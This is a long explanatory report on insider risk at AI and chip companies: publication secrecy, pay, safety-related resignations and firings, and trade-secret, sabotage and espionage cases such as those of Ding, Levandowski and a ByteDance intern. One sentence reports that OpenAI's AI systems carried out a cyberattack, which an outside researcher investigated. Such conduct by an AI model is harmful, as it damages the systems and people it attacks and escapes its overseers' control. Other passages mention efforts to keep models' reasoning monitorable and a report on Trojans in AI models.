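Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a laboratory that became more restrictive about publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had made research harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind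 is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

Google's competitors built their businesses on the transformer, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes the stricter review as aimed at papers that could help competitors. An AI company that wants to keep its methods from foreign intelligence services also has to publish less about them. But the restrictions may feel like a broken promise to someone who joined to publish. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

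Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend machine-learning systems, left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains that getting papers approved had become much harder and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and blamed the leadership. He complained mainly about a lack of openness, because he thinks scientists should publish security flaws by default, and he did not mention losing personal credit. He sent colleagues a longer explanation, kept the details of his internal complaints private, and joined Anthropic.

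In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. These figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules. It also coincided with large offers from rivals and falling morale, so the figures can't show how much the rules contributed.

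Secrecy is common elsewhere too. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent and that companies disclose little about how they train them, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). A study led by John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who investigates the quality of research, found that 166 of 317 AI companies that had reached a value of more than a billion dollars had never led a published paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. At OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, only eight researchers had written five or more of the papers the study counted.

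The study appeared in July 2026 and had not yet been peer reviewed. Many of OpenAI's 4,500 employees are not researchers, and the team could not see work that circulated only inside a company or appeared under another affiliation. The team also measured how much these companies publish but did not check whether they publish less than before. So we can't estimate from the study how many people have done publishable work without public credit, though at some of these companies the number must be large.

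### Prestige in a nuclear weapons laboratory

Weapons scientists have worked under much stricter secrecy for decades and still built reputations. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had once campaigned against nuclear weapons, moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the people who designed them there. He had been impressed by a debate with a scientist from the weapons laboratory there, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. He later wrote a chapter on prestige and creativity among weapons scientists for a book about credit in science.

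Gusterson told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, in *Designed for death*, that life at the laboratory had revolved around designing and testing new weapons. The designers "really lived for" improving old designs, for instance by making a weapon smaller and lighter. A successful test gave a designer something to show for years of work, even though most people would never know whose design it was.

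When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, weapons scientists felt some pain and bitterness, according to Gusterson, because they could no longer test complete weapons. They had accepted secrecy as part of the job, but they had built their working lives around these tests. An AI researcher might similarly care less about publishing than about using the company's largest computers or seeing her method in the next model. If so, an AI company could keep its secrets and still give people recognition, provided that credit inside the company was fair.

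The comparison has limits. Livermore's scientists knew when they joined that most of their work would be secret, whereas many AI researchers began at laboratories that published freely. Weapons designers also had few other places to do their work. Gusterson (2005) describes three generations of designers, in which an early period of founding ideas was followed by one of filling in gaps, presumably leaving later designers with fewer chances to make a name for themselves. AI researchers can still leave and start a company around a new idea.

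### Pay

For some researchers, pay has become another public measure of worth. Nolan compares the competition for AI staff to a professional sports draft, with comparable salaries and shares that can turn early employees into billionaires. Shares can create large gaps in wealth between people who do similar work. An engineer who joined a company two years before a colleague may be many times richer, mainly because the share price rose in between.

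Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* traces very high pay offers to the legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly achieves ten times as much as his peers, and objects that science is a team sport. If that is right, a company that pays one member of a team vastly more than the others is probably overstating that person's share of the work, and the others may well notice. But a rare specialist could still be worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on computing, even if he couldn't do much without the team.

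There is little public evidence about how colleagues have reacted to these pay gaps. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic had contributed to departures. People clearly respond to pay, but wanting a better offer is different from feeling cheated by a colleague's salary. If AI staff are like the factory workers Skarlicki and Folger surveyed, unfair pay alone may not make them retaliate. A company that can explain why one researcher earns more than another may avoid much of the anger, even if the difference is huge.

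### Does any of this make researchers easier to recruit?

The NeurIPS studies show that judgements of research are noisy and that authors expect more favourable ones than they get, and the Schmidhuber dispute shows how long an argument over credit can last. The link from these to espionage is an inference based on American spy cases, in which recognition was rarely the main motive. Most of those spies worked for the government, and there is no comparable count for AI researchers.

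Unlike many of those spies, AI researchers can also change employers easily. Zeki found that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Someone who feels undervalued can often legally get a better title, more money and a more appreciative manager within a few months. Pay is high even outside the most technical jobs. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in fields such as economics. A handler would struggle to compete with that, and a researcher with such prospects has much more to lose by spying.

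But not everyone can leave so easily. Carlini called his freedom to quit over a disagreement "a huge privilege". TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that kept some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year. A visa tied to one employer can also make it hard to leave. Secrecy may add to the difficulty, because a junior researcher who has published nothing has little to show another company, and her reputation depends on what her present managers say about her. Famous researchers, whose disputes get the most attention, can probably leave most easily.

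High pay doesn't always satisfy the wish for recognition. James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen, the two Pentagon employees whom Tai-Shen Kuo cultivated, had respectable careers and still liked being treated as experts. A well-paid researcher who can't publish might enjoy an invitation to lecture or advise for the same reason, though nearly all such invitations are genuine.

Resentment over credit is far too common among researchers to serve as a warning sign. A company would do better to teach its staff to notice when a stranger praises the company's unpublished work, since the stranger may have learned about it from an insider.

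## What happens when AI staff lose arguments over safety or strategy, or leave on bad terms?

AI company staff who lose arguments over safety or strategy have mostly made public statements, sued, started new organisations or joined a rival. A researcher may object because she thinks her company is about to release something dangerous or is spending billions on the wrong method, and she may not care about credit at all. Handlers look for unhappy people, so these disputes could interest them. But the people in the known cases usually made their complaints public, which someone planning to spy would probably avoid.

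### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what people do when an organisation disappoints them. Hirschman called leaving "exit". He called the alternative "voice", which his later *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes as complaining while remaining a member, in the hope of improving matters. Loyalty is the attachment that makes someone slow to leave, and it often makes them more likely to complain first.

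Hirschman originally assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving an organization unless they feel loyal to it, whereas voicing disagreement takes time, effort and perhaps money. An employee who leaves an AI company may give up shares worth far more than a year's salary, or may lose very little because a rival offers more. Voicing disagreement in an internal discussion channel is easy compared with opposing the chief executive.

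Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, fails to persuade her company to delay a model. She can appeal to the board, organise a petition, accept the decision and stay, or resign. She can also combine some of these. Hirschman (2008) points out in *Exit and voice* that exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) are not mutually exclusive, and AI researchers often resign and then publish their reasons.

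Revenge doesn't fit Hirschman's model very well. *Extending the Hirschman Model*, a paper about dissatisfied consumers, proposes adding retaliation and grudge-holding to it. Spying is a strange form of retaliation, because an insider who spies gives up both the relief of leaving and any chance of persuading the company's leaders.

### Two disputed papers at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its employees. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

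Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and that Gebru had chosen to resign. Her managers also objected to an email she had written criticising the company's diversity efforts. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Gebru later founded an independent research institute.

Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to Axios, she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. An employee who collects evidence for a complaint can look a lot like a thief to a security team that doesn't yet know why she wanted the files.

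Satrajit Chatterjee and Google disagreed about whether a scientific result was right. In 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that their AI system could arrange the components of a computer chip in hours, at least as well as human engineers could. Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a rebuttal. Google declined to publish the rebuttal, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and dismissed him in March 2022. He sued, claiming that Google had punished him for objecting.

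Goldie gave *The New York Times* a different account. She said Chatterjee had asked to manage the project in 2019, that she and Mirhoseini had turned him down, and that he had since waged a campaign of misinformation against them. Even if he did ask to manage the project, that wouldn't show whether the rebuttal was sound.

### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever had already lost a larger argument in November 2023, when he and other board members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) mentions.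 Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had resigned that April, saying he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His departure helped expose OpenAI's exit terms. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising it, or even from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales that let them turn their equity into cash.

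Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that company documents bearing Altman's signature gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. He and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and he later founded a group that forecasts AI progress.

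These terms penalized people for speaking after they left. A person who signed had already given up the chance to change the company from inside, and couldn't tell a future employer or a friend why she had left. Such a person might have welcomed a discreet listener, though this is only a guess.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 after accusing him of leaking. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its methods or model weights. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a security incident and received a formal warning. According to him, the alleged leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said the company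 told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, which contradicts his account, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security. Aschenbrenner published a long series of essays that again urged AI companies to protect their secrets from China, and he started an investment fund. He doesn't fit well with any theory of disgruntled spies, because he was complaining that OpenAI was poorly protected against spying.

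### Arguments over strategy

Disputes over strategy often lead to new companies. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues and co-founded Anthropic the next year, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence, but Meta kept investing in them. In 2025 Meta brought in Alexandr Wang, a much younger entrepreneur, to lead a new laboratory, and LeCun had to report to him. That November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company that would build AI able to learn how the physical world works, and said Meta would be a partner. He was blunter about Wang in a later interview with the *Financial Times*: "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He may have spoken from wounded pride, a belief in scientific freedom, or both.

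In January 2026, Mira Murati, chief executive of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. OpenAI almost immediately announced that it had hired him back, along with two of his colleagues. *Wired* reported an unnamed source's allegation that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, but could not verify it. OpenAI told its staff that it did not share Murati's concerns. Zoph disputes the suggestion of misconduct and says Thinking Machines dismissed him after learning that he planned to leave.

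Companies make such accusations fairly readily when they are competing for the same people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, alleging that they had taken trade secrets, and that OpenAI made a similar claim in November about a man who had gone back to Apple. OpenAI and the two employees deny Apple's claims. OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple.

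### Resignations over safety and values in 2026

Several resignations in February 2026 drew attention to AI companies' values. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced hers in *The New York Times* as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she worried that a company that depended on advertising revenue would be tempted to use this information to manipulate them, though she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI said advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations.

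When he left Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards there, wrote that the "world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) also quotes his complaint about constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He wrote that he had seen this in himself as well as in the organisation, so his letter is hard to read as simply a grievance against Anthropic.

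Military work caused the next disputes. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on what she called "principle" after the company announced a partnership with the US Defense Department, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). The dispute at Google lasted for months. In 2025 the company had dropped its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI.

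Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried several ways to change Google's policy from inside before he left. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration authorities, then campaigned against a Pentagon contract without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He posted in internal channels, collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's Chief Scientist, and sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language. Google signed a deal anyway, and he resigned.

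Turner had calculated that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if about ten hard-to-replace people were ready to leave. If he is right, most staff can't do much by threatening to quit, and they need numbers or a famous ally. Fortune reported that British DeepMind employees voted in May 2026 to form a union over military contracts. Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner told NDTV that those commitments are not binding.

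In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing to build superhuman AI first because they trusted nobody else to do it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

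Coxon's post reached millions of people, and several members of Congress responded (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down. This doesn't prove that Coxon changed their minds, since more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow the work.

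Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left at about the same time but waited three months to explain why. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he was no longer sure the company made the world better. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race and has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because its case for staying ahead depends on their being worse. But the letter shows no wish for revenge. He praises the company's research and its recent sacrifices for safety, and calls its chief executive caring.

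### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. They wanted companies to avoid designs that make a model's written reasoning harder for people to monitor. Balesni had written a proposal for an agreement between companies and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He had also shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, after removing company secrets. Korbak had worked with Greenblatt on an investigation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI systems.

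In September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model. Security staff suspected that the details had come through Greenblatt, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

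OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company has not said publicly what the breach was.

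Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny passing confidential information to anyone outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they add that the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits, so they had no reason to leak. Greenblatt denies being the source. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

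Without OpenAI's evidence, an outsider can't decide who is right. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but Korbak calls them ordinary good practice in Silicon Valley. If he is right, they are weak evidence of leaking. The effect on colleagues may not depend on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Wang warned OpenAI's remaining staff that they could be next, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

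### What the leavers did next

Some of these people moved to a rival or founded an organisation, Chatterjee went to court, and many of the rest published their complaints. Zoph and Leike had new employers within weeks. Some employers accused them of leaking to journalists or outside researchers, breaking internal rules, or dealing with competitors, but none accused them of working for a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence and counterintelligence services seldom publish what they know, so the lack of an accusation doesn't prove innocence, but it isn't a reason for suspicion either.

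The list is also a biased sample, since it includes only people whose disputes reached the press, usually because they wanted them to. An insider who had turned to a foreign intelligence service would have every reason to avoid a public argument, stay in the job and sound contented. The cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what open dissenters do, but very little about how many secret ones there are.

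Open dissent can work, which gives people a reason to prefer it. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear being seen as "the bad guys" by their own staff, because that would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements supports his argument, but Turner's experience at Google does not. Turner responded by writing a long public essay, though someone else who had tried everything and lost might become cynical.

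### Principle and wounded pride

Principled dissent rests on reasons that would still apply if the organisation had treated the dissenter well, whereas wounded pride is a form of disgruntlement. Judging from what Turner wrote, a promotion and an apology would probably not have resolved his objection to a weapons contract.

Outsiders can seldom separate a disagreement over substance from a personal grievance, because the company usually ignores a person's advice and slights them at the same time. Gebru objected both to Google's handling of her paper and to its treatment of women and minorities, and then lost her job. LeCun disagreed with Meta's strategy and had to report to a man he considered inexperienced. Someone in either position could be right about the substance and also feel insulted.

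Both sides also have an interest in how a departure is explained. The person leaving looks better if he resigned on principle, and the company looks better if he was difficult or careless with secrets. Confidentiality agreements and employment law keep much of the evidence private, so observers tend to assume the motive they hope for. When Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company, Turner welcomed the departure as honouring Dean's old pledge not to support autonomous weapons. Turner himself notes that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon deal, and Dean said the team wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.

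Even the person who leaves may not fully know why. Zarkesh writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left." He means the reasoning that kept him at Anthropic, but people can presumably deceive themselves about their reasons for leaving too.

An employee's conduct is easier to judge than their motives. Turner did not reproduce his petition, because he had told signatories that it was not public. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* he says he has mostly kept to his own actions, public information and official communications, even though this meant cutting material that would have supported his case. This care doesn't reveal his motive, because people can be careful or reckless whether they act from pride or principle. A security team only needs to know whether someone has protected the company's secrets, which it can judge without deciding whether their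 feelings were hurt.

### What could still interest a handler

A handler can learn from public complaints who is unhappy, where they work and what they care about, which might previously have taken months of friendship. But a well-known critic is hard to recruit, because the employer is already watching them or they have left and lost their access. Their stated beliefs may also give them a reason to refuse. A researcher who wants AI development to slow down would undermine her own cause by giving a model's weights to another government that is trying to catch up.

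Staff who agree with the critics but have stayed may interest a recruiter more than those who left, because they still have access. Mint reported that more than two dozen sources familiar with disagreements at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios in the autumn of 2026, and that researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. This means some staff are used to discussing company matters privately with outsiders. Talking to a reporter about a disagreement isn't a step towards espionage, but a handler could pose as one of those outsiders.

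People who leave can also lose their friends, routine and position. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI was "much more than a job for us" and that its mission had been central to their lives. People who lose work like that may be lonely for a while. Famous AI researchers usually have allies and an audience, but a less well-known engineer who leaves after a private quarrel may have few people to turn to.

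Former employees also take knowledge with them, even if they leave every file behind. They may remember which training methods failed, what the company plans to build next and who is good at what. Zarkesh says a laboratory's most closely guarded information includes the lineage of its base models and how fast their prediction errors are falling. Much of this will go out of date within months, and a memory is a poor substitute for a model's weights. But knowing that an approach failed could save a competitor an expensive experiment.

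In the three months after he left, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other laboratories, people in AI safety and journalists. This is a normal and lawful way to rethink a career. Someone who does this will meet many strangers who are curious about her old employer and sympathetic about why she left, and nearly all of them will be who they say they are. She can talk freely with any of them about her reasons for leaving, as long as she doesn't share the company's technical secrets.

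## Have aggrieved insiders in AI and chip companies stolen, sabotaged or spied?

No public case shows a foreign intelligence service recruiting an AI company employee by exploiting a grievance. Insiders at AI and chip companies have stolen secrets, and one intern reportedly sabotaged a model because he was unhappy about resources. But the people with the best-documented grievances joined rivals or allegedly did damage. The one technology employee whom a court has clearly linked to a foreign state acted for money.

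The Chinese authorities give accounts of two men whose resentment at work led them to spy. Neither worked for an AI company, and in both accounts the employee approached the foreign intelligence service first.

| Insider | What happened | Foreign state | Grievance or recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern at ByteDance | Company dismissed and sued him for disrupting model training | None alleged | Unhappy about resources, according to unnamed sources |
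| Liang Mong-song, TSMC | Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015 | None alleged | Reportedly passed over for promotion |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft; later pardoned | None alleged | Reportedly lost a contest to lead his project |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Convicted of seven counts of trade-secret theft; appealing | Alleged, but the judge found the evidence insufficient | Ambition; no known grievance |
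| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Convicted of spying | Saudi Arabia | Money; no known grievance |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged under a recording law; pleads not guilty | Prosecutors allege contacts with Saudi officials, but have not charged him as an agent | No motive established |
| Huang Yu, Chinese cryptography technician | Sentenced to death | Not named | Resentment over losing his job, according to state television |
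| Liu, Chinese research engineer | Sentenced to death | Not named | Felt unfairly treated, according to the security ministry |

### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. Chinese news outlets quoted unnamed people who said he was dissatisfied with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance said that claims of thousands of disrupted chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility.

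That December, an image-generation paper that the intern had written as first author with ByteDance colleagues won a best-paper award at NeurIPS. The award came months after the alleged sabotage and doesn't show whether his managers had undervalued him.

If the unnamed sources are right, this is the clearest example of a workplace grievance behind an attack on an AI model. A researcher needs computers to test his ideas, so he may take being refused them as a judgement on his work. But someone who disrupts his colleagues' training runs might also hope to free up computing time for himself, and nobody has publicly tested either explanation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, cites the case as a sign that even junior insiders could seriously threaten AI models. It notes that information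 about the case is limited and doesn't suggest a motive.

The alleged offence also fits the earlier finding that revenge is a much more common motive among saboteurs than among spies. No one has suggested that this intern had a foreign buyer.

### Two men who went to rivals

Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to the Taiwanese magazine *CommonWealth*, he had hoped to be promoted when the head of research retired in 2006, but the company chose someone else and moved him to a less important post. He later told a court that he had felt humiliated. He left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with close links to Samsung, and in 2011 joined Samsung, one of TSMC's main competitors.

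TSMC sued him, arguing that he was giving its secrets to Samsung. In 2014 a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, although his non-compete agreement had already expired. The supreme court upheld the ban. These were civil rulings, so he was not convicted of theft. Samsung also offered him a senior post and a chance to run ambitious projects, which would have been good reasons to accept even if he had never felt slighted.

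Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip maker, in 2017. In December 2020 the board appointed one of his former superiors at TSMC as vice-chairman, and Liang offered to resign, writing that he no longer felt respected or trusted, but he stayed. He seems to have cared a lot about recognition throughout his career, but he responded to both slights openly, leaving after the first and threatening to leave after the second.

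Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, is a useful comparison because Google had paid him about $120 million. *The New Yorker* reported in 2018 that he had lost a contest with a colleague to lead the project. In 2016 he left to found a self-driving truck company, which Uber soon bought. According to the US Department of Justice, he had downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected Google server.

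Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. In 2020 the judge, who called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen, sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served the sentence. Ambition seems to explain the theft better than need does, but he might have wanted his own company even if Google had put him in charge.

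Most of the other known cases in the industry also involve someone changing jobs. Reese and colleagues list former Tesla engineers accused of taking code for the company's driver-assistance system to a Chinese firm, and a Yahoo engineer accused of taking hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI. These accusations come from employers, which have little reason to mention how they treated the people they are suing.

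### What Linwei Ding wanted

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that lets its data centres train large AI models. He copied confidential documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents, totalling about 14,000 pages.

Accounts differ on whether the thefts began before or after a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) put the first thefts in 2021, shortly after the offer, but the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) dates the first upload to 21 May 2022. Around the start of that summer, after the uploads had begun, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company, indicating that the executive had offered him the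 post of chief technology officer.

So the copying began before the emails, probably by a few weeks. But prosecutors dated only the emails, and the first conversation could have taken place earlier. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes Ding as already being courted when he began to steal. Prosecutors also told the jury that he was looking for technology jobs in China while he copied files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The simplest reading is that he was already planning a move and gathering material for it, whether or not he had a firm offer.

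Money was part of the attraction. Rongshu offered 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800, or roughly $178,000 a year), plus a bonus and shares. The salary may well have been less than Google was paying him in salary and shares together, but shares in a successful start-up could have made him rich. Prosecutors said he was secretly working to enrich himself and two Chinese companies.

But Ding doesn't seem to have wanted only a better-paid job. By May 2023 he had founded a company, Zhisuan, and become its chief executive. The Wire China (2026) describes his pitch to investors in Beijing that November as an attempt to become the successful entrepreneur he dreamed of being. Ding, a mid-level engineer at Google, claimed on one slide to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing systems with tens of thousands of chips.

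Ambition therefore explains more of Ding's conduct than money alone, and part of his ambition was for status. Since Herbig defines the recognition motive mainly as ambition, a researcher using her categories could reasonably count recognition among his motives. Nobody has shown that he was disgruntled. He may have thought his job title at Google was too low for his talent, but a founder can exaggerate to investors without being angry with his employer.

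Ding once used recognition as an excuse. When Google noticed new uploads in December 2023, he told its investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work there and that he had no intention of leaving. Two weeks earlier he had appeared on stage in Beijing as the head of another company, and within a week of talking to the investigator he had booked a one-way flight to China. His explanation is poor evidence of his motive, though it must have sounded believable in a field where many engineers have nothing public to show for their work.

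### Whether China was behind the theft

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the person intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

The decision depended on timing, because prosecutors had charged Ding with stealing the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their main evidence that he was interested in working with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a June hearing at which a prosecutor argued that the jury could infer Ding had planned such a partnership from the start. Chhabria found it very hard to infer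 what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, after he had approached the state bodies, but Chhabria doubted that they had presented this to the jury as a separate theft.

Ding may still have meant to help the Chinese government, despite the acquittal. He applied to a government-backed talent programme in 2023, and Zhisuan told its followers that it would adapt Google's system to China's national conditions. But The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a Chinese company is distinct from the Chinese government. The people known to have courted him were executives and investors, and no public evidence shows an intelligence officer asking him for anything.

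In the acquittal ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But at the sentencing in September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. The engineer had an intern scan his badge while he was abroad, and an agent with a handler might have been less clumsy. That is weak evidence that he had no handler, though, because plenty of real spies have been careless.

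The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought this did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

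### Money at Twitter

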